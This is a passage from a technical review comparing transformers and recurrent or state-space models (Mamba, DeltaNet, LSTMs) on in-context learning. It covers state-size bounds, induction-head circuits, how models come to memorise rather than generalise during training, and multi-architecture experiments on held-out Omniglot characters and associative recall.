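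The practical test was a simulated slot machine with 30 arms, whose payouts arrived 16 steps late. A score of 0 meant doing no better than a model that ignores the history, and a score of 1 meant matching the ideal predictor. Mamba-2 stayed near 0 with a convolution spanning 16 tokens and improved when the convolution spanned 17, just enough to reach back 16 steps. Arda and colleagues counted a score of 0.8 as success. They report a 5.2-fold difference in the size needed to reach it: the smallest successful transformer needed 25,697 numbers, counting both weights and cache, while the smallest successful Mamba-2 needed 4,909.

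**Finding by content.** With keys, the relevant input could be at many different distances, so a fixed offset can't find it. Softmax attention compares the current key with all the stored ones and picks out the match. The vectors only need to be long enough to tell $R$ keys apart, which takes a width of order $\log R$. Any key could come next, so a state-space model has to keep the latest input for every key in its state. In the class that Arda and colleagues analyse, this takes a state width of order at least $R/\log R$, which is exponentially larger than the transformer's width, and they construct a state of order $R$ that works. Unlike the copying theorem, which counts bits, this bound holds even if every number in the state has unlimited precision. Without the softmax, attention with a fixed number of layers has regret proportional to the number of labels, at any width.

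The table gives the smallest tested width at which two-layer models reached a score of 0.8 on a version of the slot-machine task with keys. For Mamba-2, width means the number of state entries per layer.

| Number of keys | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 16 | 10 | 256 |
| 32 | 12 | 1,024 |
| 64 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 128 | 24 | none up to 16,384 |

The width the transformer needs hardly changes as the number of keys grows, while the width Mamba-2 needs quadruples each time the number doubles. That is faster growth than the theory requires, probably in part because of training. With 128 keys, Mamba-2 scored 0.28 at a width of 8,192 but only 0.19 at 16,384, although the wider model could have matched the narrower one by leaving half its state unused. Mamba-2 did succeed with 128 keys on an easier version of the task.

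The transformer's exponential advantage in width does not give it an exponential saving in memory, because it stores a key and a value of that width for every token in its window, in each layer. In the tests with 64 keys, its cache holds 12,288 numbers, against 8,192 in Mamba-2's state. The transformer uses more running memory there, but it works without selecting in advance what to keep.

### Where a summary is enough

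A fixed-size state is less limiting when a few numbers can summarize all the examples. *Mamba Can Learn Low-Dimensional Targets In-Context via Test-Time Feature Learning* (Oh, Huang and Suzuki, 2025) studies labels that depend on the input through one hidden direction, $y \approx g(\beta^\top x)$. It proves that a trained Mamba model needs fewer examples in the prompt than a transformer without softmax, and about as many as a transformer with softmax. Mamba's gate applies a nonlinear function to each label as the example enters the state, which helps the state accumulate evidence about $\beta$. The proof covers a simplified Mamba layer trained with a single gradient step, with a small network then fitted on top.

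*Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2024) trained each model from scratch on one task at a time, with roughly equal numbers of parameters, and its results fit the same division. Mamba matched the transformer on linear regression, sparse linear regression and small neural networks, but did worse on decision trees. It failed at retrieval with random vectors. Given 32 pairs and asked for the partners of 16 of them, Mamba had a mean squared error of 0.15, while the transformer's was below one millionth.

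Transformers did worse than Mamba on another task. Each input was a list of ten numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label was the product of the numbers at two positions, which stayed the same throughout the prompt. Transformers with up to 24 layers did no better than guessing after a million training steps, while a two-layer Mamba learned the task easily. The prompt fits easily into either model's memory, so this gap, like the failures at copying short strings, has to do with how well the models learn the task during training.

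### What hybrids and newer recurrent designs changed

Park and colleagues combined the two architectures in MambaFormer, which replaces the feed-forward blocks of a transformer with Mamba blocks and starts with a Mamba block in place of positional encoding. It retrieved vectors about as accurately as the transformer and learned the product task about as quickly as Mamba. They also replaced the middle two of eight Mamba blocks with one attention block and one Mamba block, which reduced the retrieval error from 0.15 to 0.00006. So a model doesn't need attention in every layer to look things up, and the large pretrained hybrids also use it in only some of their layers.

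Newer recurrent designs have mostly made training easier. Mamba and Mamba-2 multiply the state by a decay factor at each step, so old content fades. DeltaNet uses the update

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\big(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\big) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top,$$

which removes some of what the state holds under the current key $k_t$ before writing the new value $v_t$, and leaves content under unrelated keys alone. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that one-layer DeltaNet models learned associative recall over a wide range of learning rates, much as two-layer transformers do, while Mamba-2 was only slightly more stable than Mamba. They suspect the decay factor, because it weakens the training signal from distant tokens.

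They also found that the usual order reverses in single-layer models. A well-tuned Mamba recalled 99 percent of the pairs, while attention recalled 2 percent. Adding a short convolution to attention raised its recall to 99 percent. Comparisons of single layers are therefore a poor guide to full models.

DeltaNet's update doesn't remove the limit on finding items by content. Arda and colleagues' lower bound still applies when the first layer uses this update, so the state has to grow almost in proportion to the number of keys. Avoiding this growth requires some access to the earlier tokens themselves, which a hybrid's attention layers provide.

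### From capacity to generalisation

Most of these results concern capacity, meaning what an architecture can do with suitable weights. Arda and colleagues say that their theory doesn't address which weights training finds. Their practical tests do involve training, but the test sequences come from the same distribution as the training sequences. They also report only the best of many runs, some of which had help from the starting weights or an extra training phase. Success in these tests shows that the architecture can do the task, but it is weak evidence about prompts unlike those seen in training.

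The gap is easy to see in the copying task. Suppose all the training strings come from a fixed list of 1,024 strings, each 100 symbols long. To copy one, a recurrent network needs to remember only which string it was, which takes 10 bits, because its weights can store the list. Copying a random string of the same length at test time requires remembering 500 bits. The network's state may have room for 10,000 bits, but training never required it to use more than 10.

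A transformer in the same position has every symbol of the new string in its cache. But it too could have learned to recognise the listed strings and reproduce them from its weights. It would then copy the new string wrongly, even though the correct answer is in its cache. As with the two predictors for Mr. Bucket, we can't tell from the training loss which rule it learned.

A capacity bound can therefore show when a model will fail, but not when it will succeed. If a new prompt requires more information than the state can hold, the model will fail however well it was trained. If the information fits, or if the model is a transformer, success still depends on whether the model learned to use the information in the prompt rather than match the prompt to its training data. Checking this requires looking inside the model or testing it on content that its stored associations can't cover. Experiments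 that vary the size of the state and then test on new data sets, discussed later, give more direct evidence on this than any bound.

Park and colleagues ran one such test, with mixed results. They trained models on linear regression prompts in which a random 90 percent of the examples were replaced by the same dummy example, then tested them on clean prompts. Mamba did better than the transformer. When they instead replaced half the examples with varied dummies, the transformer did better on clean prompts. Both versions only require estimating 20 coefficients, so the bounds on copying and lookup don't predict either result.

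## Circuits that copy: skip-trigrams and induction heads

Researchers have used the term "skip-trigram" for two different rules, both of which can complete "Mr. Wonka … Mr." with "Wonka". The term comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which analyzed very small transformers. There, a skip-trigram is a triple of particular tokens, X … Y → Z. If X occurred earlier and the current token is Y, the model raises the probability of Z. One of the paper's examples is "Israel … K → nes", which helps a model spell "Knesset". Riechers and colleagues use the term for the repeated-pair pattern [A][B] … [A] → [B], in which A and B can be any tokens.

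Skip-trigrams and the repeated-pair pattern are easy to confuse because they overlap. "Wonka … Mr. → Wonka" is a skip-trigram in the strict sense, with X and Z the same token, and it is also what the repeated-pair pattern gives when A is "Mr." and B is "Wonka". But a strict skip-trigram covers only one triple, which a model has to learn from texts that contain it, while the repeated-pair pattern covers every pair of tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, many of which will never occur in training.

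The lookup predictor failed on Mr. Bucket, an unseen pair, because it had stored triples, while the copying predictor succeeded because it followed the pattern. So when Riechers and colleagues expect induction heads to handle "skip trigrams" outside the training support, they are reasonable if the term means the pattern but wrong if it means stored triples.

### A table of triples in one attention head

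Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that have one attention layer and no feed-forward blocks. Each head in such a model does two jobs. Its queries and keys determine how much the current token attends to each earlier token, and its values determine what an attended token does to the prediction. Write $a$ for the earlier token, $b$ for the current one and $c$ for a candidate next token. The head's contribution to the score of $c$ is then roughly a product:

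$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c).$$

This product form causes a characteristic error. Suppose one head has learned "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", so let $f_1$ be 1 in both cases. It must also raise both "mind" and "bay" when it attends to "keep", so let $f_2$ be 2 for both. The head then adds 2 to the score of the last word in each correct phrase, but also in "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Other numbers don't prevent this, because the ratio between what the head adds to "mind" and what it adds to "bay" depends only on $f_2$, which doesn't involve the current token. Other heads and the direct effect of "in" or "at" on the next token can correct some of this error. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained models.

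The product is a simplification. Attention proportions add up to one, so strong attention to one earlier token weakens the effect of all the others. A single layer can therefore express some interactions that a list of independent triples could not. Even so, it learns about particular tokens and their relations to each other.

Most heads in these one-layer models use the table for crude copying. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the probability of whatever token they attended to. They attended to tokens that could plausibly come next, based on which tokens tended to follow which in the training data.

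Such a head may already be able to copy "Bucket" because it learned to do so after "Charlie", but training never rewarded it for attending to "Bucket" from "Mr.". It might still do so if the embedding of "Bucket" (the vector that represents the token inside the model) resembles the embeddings of surnames that did follow "Mr.". Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) prove in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* that one attention layer without softmax can represent every possible table of pairwise effects exactly only if its embeddings have as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens. Language models have far fewer dimensions, so the entries in their tables depend on each other, and what a model learns about some pairs also affects how it treats similar pairs it hasn't seen. A one-layer model trained on thousands of surnames might well copy "Bucket", while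 one trained only on Wonka and Dursley would have few similar pairs to generalize from.

### Matching a token and copying its successor

With a second attention layer, a model no longer needs to know which tokens plausibly follow which. Take the prompt "Mr. Bucket … Mr.":

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one before it and copies that token's embedding into a spare part of the current vector. The vector at "Bucket" now holds two facts: this token is "Bucket", and "Mr." came before it.
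2. In a later layer, an induction head forms a query from the second "Mr." and compares it with the "came before" part of every earlier vector. The match is at "Bucket".
3. The induction head copies the token at the matching position, which raises the probability of "Bucket".

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. At the start, the vectors for "Bucket" and the second "Mr." have nothing in common, so a query from "Mr." can't pick out "Bucket" until an earlier layer has marked it as following "Mr."

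Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, reduce the circuit to two numbers. One, $\delta$, measures how strongly the first layer prefers the previous token. The other, $\beta$, measures how strongly the second layer prefers a match. If $\delta$ is very large, the attention from the last position $N$ to an earlier position $j$ satisfies

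$$\log A_{Nj} = \beta \cdot \mathbf{1}[x_{j-1} = x_N] - \log Z,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and $Z$ makes the proportions add up to one. All matches get the same weight. If a text contains "Mr. Wonka" three times and "Mr. Bucket" once, a sharply tuned circuit gives "Wonka" a probability of about 3/4 and "Bucket" about 1/4. Real induction heads can be more elaborate, and some match several preceding tokens instead of one.

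The formula isn't specific to any token. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a two-layer model by choosing tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeating the sequence three times. Such text is far from anything in the training data, and learning which words usually follow which doesn't help predict it. The induction heads still attended to the right positions.

### What copying needs from new material

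The circuit works on new material only under certain conditions, and the most important is that the new tokens have usable embeddings. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, examined how the two layers fit together in a trained model. They multiplied the matrix through which the first layer writes by the matrix through which the second layer compares, and the product $W$ was close to a multiple of the identity plus noise. The matching score for two embeddings $x$ and $y$ is then

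$$x^\top W y \approx \lambda\, x^\top y,$$

which is large when the vectors resemble each other, whatever tokens they represent. The match relies mostly on a small number of directions in the embedding space, though, so a new token has to be distinguishable along those directions.

A new pairing of known tokens meets this condition, because training has already shaped both embeddings. A token that never occurred in training is harder to copy. Its embedding still has random starting values, which may be enough for the token to match an earlier occurrence of itself. But training has only updated the token's output weights in ways that lower its probability, so the circuit could find the right position and still fail to produce the token.

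Many experiments on "new" items avoid this problem. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the held-out characters reach the model through an image encoder, which computes a usable vector from the pixels, and the labels the transformer has to copy appeared in training. Language models mostly avoid it too, because their tokenizers turn a new word, such as a made-up surname, into a new sequence of known tokens.

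The circuit also depends on position, because its previous-token head has to find the token one step back. If a model learns a separate vector for each position, the vectors beyond the trained length are untrained, and the circuit can fail at this first step even when every token in the prompt appeared in training.

Attention also has to stay sharp. With one match among $n$ positions, the formula above gives the match a share of

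$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + n - 1}.$$

For $\beta = 10$, the true match gets 99.6 percent of the attention among 100 positions, 69 percent among 10,000 and about 2 percent among a million. To keep this share constant, $\beta$ has to grow with the logarithm of the length. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, give some reason to expect training to increase $\beta$. They studied a simplified model with a fixed previous-token layer and proved that, under certain conditions, successful training keeps enlarging the matching weights, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Attention then concentrates more and more on the true match, but any real training run stops at a finite $\beta$.

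Finally, the rule has to be general. Gonon and colleagues point out that if copying helps only after a small, fixed set of tokens in training, a model can memorise the set and copy only after those tokens. A transformer trained on the Wonka–Dursley texts could learn to copy whatever followed "Mr." earlier in the text but fail to copy after "Mrs.".

### When training produces the general rule

Song and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 64 tokens, from a vocabulary of 64, in which a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens occurred twice among random filler. In training, some tokens were much more common than others. In the test, all were equally common and the repeated segment was 25 tokens long. A two-layer model with one head per layer at first learned only which tokens were frequent, which didn't help on the test. Around step 2,000, its error dropped abruptly on both training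 and test sequences, and the two layers' matrices aligned at the same moment. A one-layer model never learned more than the token frequencies.

That test is not strictly out of support, because random filler can lengthen a repeat by chance. A variant of the experiment comes closer. Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a fixed pool, so every training sequence contained some segment from the pool twice. A test sequence that repeats a fresh segment almost never contains a pool segment twice, and without one it could not have occurred in training. With a pool of 1,000 segments, the two-layer model still learned to copy fresh ones. It needed more training as the pool shrank to 750, and with fewer than 740 segments it failed to learn the rule within 20,000 steps. With small pools it memorised the segments instead. This is good evidence that a transformer can copy out of support,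 but that its architecture doesn't guarantee it will learn to. Song and colleagues trained only transformers, so we can't tell from this experiment how other architectures would do.

Gonon and colleagues designed their task so that memorising is no use. The prompt is a list of random vectors $e_1, \ldots, e_T$ followed by a query that is correlated with one of them, at a hidden position $t_0$. The model has to output a transformed copy of the next vector:

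$$e = C e_{t_0} + \text{noise}, \qquad v = W_V e_{t_0+1} + \text{noise}.$$

The matrices $C$ and $W_V$ stay fixed, but every vector is new, so the model has no pairings to memorize. In every transformer that solved the task, from 2 to 32 layers deep, previous-token and induction heads formed just as the loss dropped.

Gonon and colleagues then froze the internal layers of a trained transformer and fitted new input and output layers for handwritten characters. The resulting model reached 90 percent accuracy with less than a third of the computation that training from scratch required. The copying circuit was therefore not specific to random vectors. But the transfer involved training the parts that give new items their embeddings, so it isn't evidence that the circuit would work on unfamiliar inputs without such training.

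### When a copying circuit gives way to stored associations

A transformer can also learn to copy from context and later stop. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 12,800 classes of handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two characters with their labels, then a query character from one of the same two classes. Every class kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either copy the label from the prompt or use the one it had memorized.

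To see which it used, Singh and colleagues tested the model on prompts with the two labels swapped. Early in training, it mostly gave the swapped label from the prompt. After roughly 20 million sequences, it mostly gave the label from training instead, and by the end it always did.

The strategy that replaced copying relied on both the model's weights and the prompt. The model did little better than chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt, but it was right 98.7 percent of the time when the label was present but next to the wrong character. Guessing between the two labels would give 50 percent. The second-layer heads had learned skip-trigrams of the form "label … query → label". They used stored knowledge to attend to the right label, and then copied it.

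The change happened almost entirely in the first layer. Its heads had attended to the previous token, which let the second layer match a character and copy the label after it. They gradually switched to attending to their own position, so the second layer received information about each label instead of the character before it. Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining the final second layer with first layers from earlier in training. Each combined model behaved almost exactly as the original had at that stage.

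At the end of training, the heads that had served as induction heads still attended to labels and copied them, but the model no longer learned new pairings from the prompt. Finding these heads is therefore not enough to show that a model will generalise. An inspection has to cover the whole path from the first layer to the output, and testing the model with swapped labels is a simple way to check the result.

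Whether copying lasted depended on the data. In the main experiment, the query was usually a different drawing from the one in the prompt, so matching the two was harder than recalling the label. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing in both places, copying persisted. They also found that the two strategies helped each other at first. The copying circuit formed sooner because it could share second-layer heads with the slower strategy that eventually replaced it.

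### How many different sources a model has to see

Gibson and colleagues measured how varied the training data must be for a transformer to keep copying from context. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from $K$ Markov chains, each a table of the probabilities of moving between ten states, and tested it on new chains. This test is out of distribution but within the support, like the fair coin in the earlier example, because every chain can produce any sequence of states.

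The transformer could use either of two good strategies. The generalising strategy, which an induction head implements, counts the states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state and predicts each in proportion to its count. The memorising strategy identifies which of the $K$ training chains produced the sequence and uses that chain's transition table, which is stored in the weights. Memorising needs less context and gives a lower training loss, but it fails on a new chain.

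Gibson and colleagues traced the memorising strategy to a different circuit, which they call a task recognition head. It encodes each pair of neighbouring states, averages the codes over the whole sequence, and decodes the average together with the current state:

$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(x_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad \hat{\pi}_n = \psi(x_n, \varphi_n).$$

When they transplanted the average $\varphi$ from a sequence of one chain into a sequence of another, the model's predictions followed the transplanted chain.

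Which circuit the model ended up with depended on $K$:

| Number of training chains | What the transformer did |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorised, and never formed an induction head |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Formed an induction head and generalised, then memorised with further training |
| Above about 7,000 | Kept generalising |

Above the lower threshold, there are enough chains that the induction head forms before the network memorises them. More chains take longer to memorise, while the induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by slowing the growth of attention to the previous token, which doubled the threshold. Giving the network each chain's identity made memorising easier and raised the threshold tenfold. Among 64 runs at $K = 94$ that differed only in their random starting points, some formed an induction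 head early and others had not formed one when training ended.

The upper threshold is less certain, because the figure of 7,000 comes from extrapolating how long models took to start memorising, and a second method gave about 5,000. The threshold seems to reflect how much a model can memorise. In a stripped-down version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the decoder lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. If this carries over to full transformers, a larger model needs more varied data to keep generalising, because it can memorise more.

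All of this fits the earlier point about tests within the support. The induction head does better on new chains because the model has not reached the lowest possible training loss. A longer or larger training run is not automatically safer either, because between the two thresholds it leads to memorising.

### Induction heads in large language models

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that extra layers and feed-forward blocks make the circuit more complex in larger models. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the early evidence from large models as mainly behavioural. Some later studies have tested the heads more directly by removing them and measuring how much worse the models performed.

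Song and colleagues tested the role of induction heads in eight language models with roughly 7 to 11 billion parameters. To find the heads, they gave each model a block of 25 random tokens followed by the same block again, and ranked heads by how strongly they attended to the earlier copy of the token that should come next. They then compared the effect of disabling the top 50 heads with that of disabling 50 chosen at random. Some test prompts replaced names or category labels with arbitrary symbols, so the model had to infer their meaning from the prompt. They concluded that success on these prompts depends heavily on induction heads.

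*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on artificial token sequences. Removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their accuracy to chance, while removing the same number of other heads did little harm. A model with 3 billion parameters lost most of its accuracy but stayed above chance, so it either had another way of doing the task or had induction heads that the search missed. These results show that language models use induction heads on unfamiliar material, but not that a model without attention would do worse.

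### Do recurrent networks have an equivalent?

Recurrent networks can implement the algorithm that an induction head carries out, and the algorithm is what matters for an unseen pair. Riechers and colleagues write that recurrent networks "cannot implement induction heads" because they lack the architectural means, but this is true only if an induction head has to be an attention head.

A state-space layer can carry out the algorithm exactly. Let $e(x)$ be the embedding of token $x$, and suppose that different tokens have perpendicular embeddings of length 1. At each step, the layer writes the current token into its state under the previous token as key, and then reads with the current token as query:

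$$S_t = S_{t-1} + e(x_t)\,e(x_{t-1})^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t\, e(x_t) = \sum_{i \le t} \mathbf{1}[x_{i-1} = x_t]\; e(x_i).$$

The output is the sum of all tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. A convolution over two tokens is enough to supply $x_{t-1}$. The rule doesn't depend on which tokens appear, so it works for "Mr. Bucket" as well as for "Mr. Wonka".

With embeddings of $d$ dimensions, the state holds $d^2$ numbers, and only $d$ tokens can have perpendicular embeddings. With more than $d$ tokens, the keys overlap, and each lookup returns a mixture of the right successor and several wrong ones. Softmax attention still has every token separately, so it can suppress the wrong successors by raising $\beta$, but this doesn't work once the tokens have been added together in a state.

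Trained models learn versions of this algorithm. *Towards Universality* (2024) examined a 24-layer Mamba language model by replacing individual internal signals with signals from an altered prompt and measuring how far the score of the correct token fell. The state of layer 17 mattered most. A short convolution there combined A and B, and the state stored the combination for later tokens to retrieve, much as a previous-token head and an induction head do together. Oddly, the combined information entered the state one token after B, and the paper does not explain why.

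In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) compared several architectures on associative recall. In prompts such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the correct answer is 3, they corrupted the first C, which ruins the answer, and then restored the internal signal at a single position after the first layer. If restoring it at the 3 repairs the answer, the first layer had attached the key to its value, as in an induction circuit. If the repair works only at the final C, the first layer had already done the whole lookup. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer, in percent, for models of width 256. The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with attention without a softmax, and Hyena uses long convolutions.

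| Architecture | Intact prompt | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Arora and colleagues found that Mamba carries out both steps of induction within one layer, although it and DeltaNet seem to do without induction. Mamba's short convolution links each key to what comes next, and its state-space component then does the retrieval. Mamba failed to learn the task without the convolution or with one that spanned a single token, but a span of two tokens was enough. On a harder task, in which keys and values need not be neighbours, Mamba succeeded even without convolutions by learning a two-layer circuit like a transformer's.

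Most of the test pairs were probably also new to the model. The prompts drew on 8,192 different keys and values. If half were keys and the pairing was random, there were about 16.8 million possible pairs, and the training set of roughly 100,000 prompts with 32 pairs each could contain at most 3.2 million of them. At least four in five test pairs would have been new, yet Mamba assigned the right answer an average probability of 90 percent. This is easier than handling new keys or values, because only the pairings were unfamiliar, but the "Mr. Bucket" example involves the same kind of novelty.

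Success on a task named after induction heads is weaker evidence. *Mamba* includes such a task with a vocabulary of 16 tokens. Recording which token last followed each of the 16 takes only 64 bits, which a fixed-size state can easily hold. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that Mamba's states are similar at matching points of a repeated sequence, and that induction needs more context to emerge in Mamba than in transformers. The similar states indicate that the model detects the repetition, but they don't show how it uses it.

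Gibson and colleagues' task recognition head offers recurrent networks another way to learn from context, because a running average fits into a fixed-size state. The head memorised the training chains in their transformer, but a stripped-down version generalised to new chains without any induction head. To do so, it had to be trained on enough different chains, and its average needed room for about $C^2$ numbers, where $C$ is the number of states. Ten states would need about 100 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens about 2.5 billion, although a prompt that uses only a few of the possible token pairs might need far fewer.

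The strongest evidence for a transformer advantage here comes from the task with random vectors. Gonon and colleagues compared transformers with a GRU and with S4, H3 (another early state-space model) and Hyena, at 2.5 to 3 million parameters and similar computation per prompt. The transformers reached the lowest loss possible given the noise. The others levelled off well above it, even with 30 times as many training steps. However, the query comes last, the order that suits a recurrent model least. The comparison also left out Based, Mamba and DeltaNet, the three designs that came closest to the transformer in Arora and colleagues' tests.

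For the GRU that matched a transformer on the Wonka–Dursley texts, the mechanism remains open, and Riechers and colleagues left it to later work.

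## Experiments with new classes, languages and data sets

Riechers and colleagues based their conjecture about transformers on a single experiment, which Chan and colleagues ran in 2022. Later experiments repeated it with more architectures or replaced the images with other kinds of new material. Together they support a narrower claim than the conjecture.

### New characters with familiar labels

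Chan and colleagues used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence contains eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model must predict. Every character keeps the same whole-number label throughout training, so a model can succeed by memorising the labels and ignoring the eight labelled images. Earlier experiments on learning from a few examples had prevented this by changing the labels or the characters from one sequence to the next.

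In some training sequences, called "bursty", the eight pairs also help a model label the query, because the query's character appears three times among them. A second character appears three times too, so the model can't just repeat the most common label. The other sequences use random characters from a set of 1,600, so the query's character is among the eight pairs in only about one in 200 sequences.

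The test is the held-out probe from the first section. It uses four drawings of each of two new characters, with 0 and 1 as the labels. Only the model's scores for 0 and 1 are compared, so random guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

Transformers passed this test only after training on suitable data. Accuracy rose with the share of bursty sequences and the number of characters. Chan and colleagues increased that number from 100 to 1,600, then to 12,800 by adding rotated and mirrored copies. Accuracy also rose when each character had several possible labels, or when the training data included all 20 drawings of a character instead of one. Most of these changes make memorising harder. Models that learned in context were usually poor at recalling labels from their weights, and vice versa. The exception was with skewed training data, in which the $x$th most common character appeared with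 probability proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 1$, roughly the skew of words in natural language, one transformer memorised the ten most common characters and still learned new ones from the prompt.

Chan and colleagues compared architectures by replacing the transformer with a plain RNN or an LSTM while keeping the same image encoder, loss and data, with 1,600 characters and 90 percent bursty sequences. They trained each architecture 15 times with 2 layers and 15 times with 12, choosing the learning rate and warm-up length at random. Transformers learned the task, but no recurrent network ever performed above chance.

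Lack of memory probably doesn't explain the recurrent networks' result. The test requires a model to tell two characters apart and remember which one is 0, and a 12-layer LSTM of width 64 has 768 numbers in its cell state alone. Better memorisation doesn't explain the result either, because the transformers recalled the labels of familiar characters as well as the recurrent networks did, or slightly better.

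The drawings were new, but they came from the same collection as the training images. The labels 0 and 1 had belonged to other characters in training, which made the test harder in one respect because the model had to override those associations. The arrangement was also slightly new, because a bursty training sequence never contains two characters four times each.

A control experiment suggests that the main difficulty for transformers was using the prompt at all, rather than handling new characters. When Chan and colleagues gave transformers familiar characters with reassigned labels, accuracy was only slightly higher than with held-out characters. The recurrent networks therefore probably failed because they did not acquire in-context learning from this training data. Showing that they generalise worse would require a recurrent network that learns in context on familiar characters but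 fails on new ones.

### Thirteen architectures and 1,512 runs

Lee and colleagues trained thirteen architectures from scratch: three recurrent networks, two convolutional networks, two transformers (the GPT-2 and Llama 2 designs), and six state-space models or close relatives. Three of their tasks were associative recall, linear regression and sorting points into clusters. Every prompt in these tasks is a new problem, so memorising answers doesn't help. They then repeated the image experiment in 1,512 runs, with bursty prompts making up 0, 50, 90 or 100 percent of the training data.

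Every run reached nearly perfect training accuracy, so each network had learned to label the images somehow. Without bursty prompts, none learned to label them from context. When 50 percent of prompts were bursty, the Llama 2 design and Hyena learned strongly from context on average. At 90 percent, the GPT-2 design, Mamba, H3 and RWKV also learned from context consistently. The three recurrent networks, the two convolutional ones, S4 and RetNet mostly memorised even when every prompt was bursty.

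The best runs differ considerably from the averages. Every architecture except the lightweight convolution learned in context to some degree in at least one setting, including the plain RNN and LSTM, which had failed in the earlier experiment. The table compares best and average runs on associative recall with 40 symbols and 31 examples, where nothing can be memorised. The last two columns follow the best run on held-out characters, with 90 percent bursty prompts. All figures are percentages, and chance on the characters is 50.

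| Architecture | Recall, best run | Recall, average of runs | Characters, peak | Characters, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 80 | 80 | 95 | 90 |
| GPT-2 | 80 | 79 | 94 | 70 |
| Mamba | 80 | 80 | 94 | 93 |
| Hyena | 79 | 74 | 95 | 78 |
| H3 | 81 | 69 | 93 | 84 |
| RetNet | 79 | 80 | 88 | 80 |
| RWKV | 80 | 55 | 79 | 55 |
| S4 | 64 | 48 | 56 | 50 |
| GRU | 71 | 24 | 82 | 57 |
| LSTM | 74 | 16 | 67 | 48 |
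| Plain RNN | 40 | 11 | 68 | 53 |
| Dynamic convolution | 61 | 48 | 55 | 53 |
| Lightweight convolution | 53 | 32 | 54 | 50 |

The best models all level off near 80 percent on recall, probably because the queried item is sometimes missing from the examples. On the characters, small differences mean little, since the lightweight convolution's accuracy varied between 48 and 54 percent even though it never learned the task. The LSTM and the plain RNN peaked at 67 or 68 percent, which is clearly above that noise but still a weak success. The GRU's 82 percent is more convincing, and its best run reached about 87 percent when every prompt was bursty.

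### Being able to learn in context and tending to

An architecture is *able* to learn in context if some training run produces a model that does it, and *tends* to do so if ordinary runs usually produce such a model. Ability and tendency can differ widely. On recall, the LSTM scored 74 percent in its best run but 16 percent on average, while Mamba and the Llama 2 design each had the same best and average scores.

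The 2022 experiment is good evidence that recurrent models tend not to learn in context, but Chan and colleagues wrote that they were "unable" to, which thirty failed runs per architecture can't establish. RetNet learned in context in only 2 of its 108 image runs, or 2 of 81 excluding the quarter that had no bursty prompts. An architecture with that success rate would fail in all of thirty independent runs nearly half the time.

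The way Chan and colleagues searched for settings may have made the recurrent networks more likely to fail. They drew learning rates from a range whose highest value was 10,000 times its lowest. On average, about four of every fifteen draws fell between 0.0001 and 0.001, the range that Lee and colleagues searched. Four draws are not many if these older networks are as sensitive to the learning rate as the modern ones that Okpekpe and Orvieto tested. Lee and colleagues attributed the recurrent networks' successes to luck with the settings.

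Even with many runs, a developer can't use training accuracy to find the good one, because it was nearly perfect in all of them. Lee and colleagues chose the best runs by validation accuracy. A developer who never tests on new material would have no reason to choose the GRU that learned in context over one that memorised.

The last column of the table shows that a model can also lose the ability. The best GPT-2 run fell from 94 to 70 percent and the best GRU run from 82 to 57, much like the transformers that Singh and colleagues later studied. Mamba stayed at 93 percent. Attention doesn't separate the strong group from the weak one, because Mamba has no attention but matches the transformers' average recall, and its best image run kept the ability longer than either of theirs. The recurrent networks that do badly on average are the older ones.

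### Chance in transformers, and a comparison on fixed rules

What transformers learn, and when, also depends partly on luck. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia language models at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points per size. One test gave the model a string of tokens, followed by the same string without its last token. Some of the smaller models never learned to supply the missing token. All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to do so, but at different times in training.

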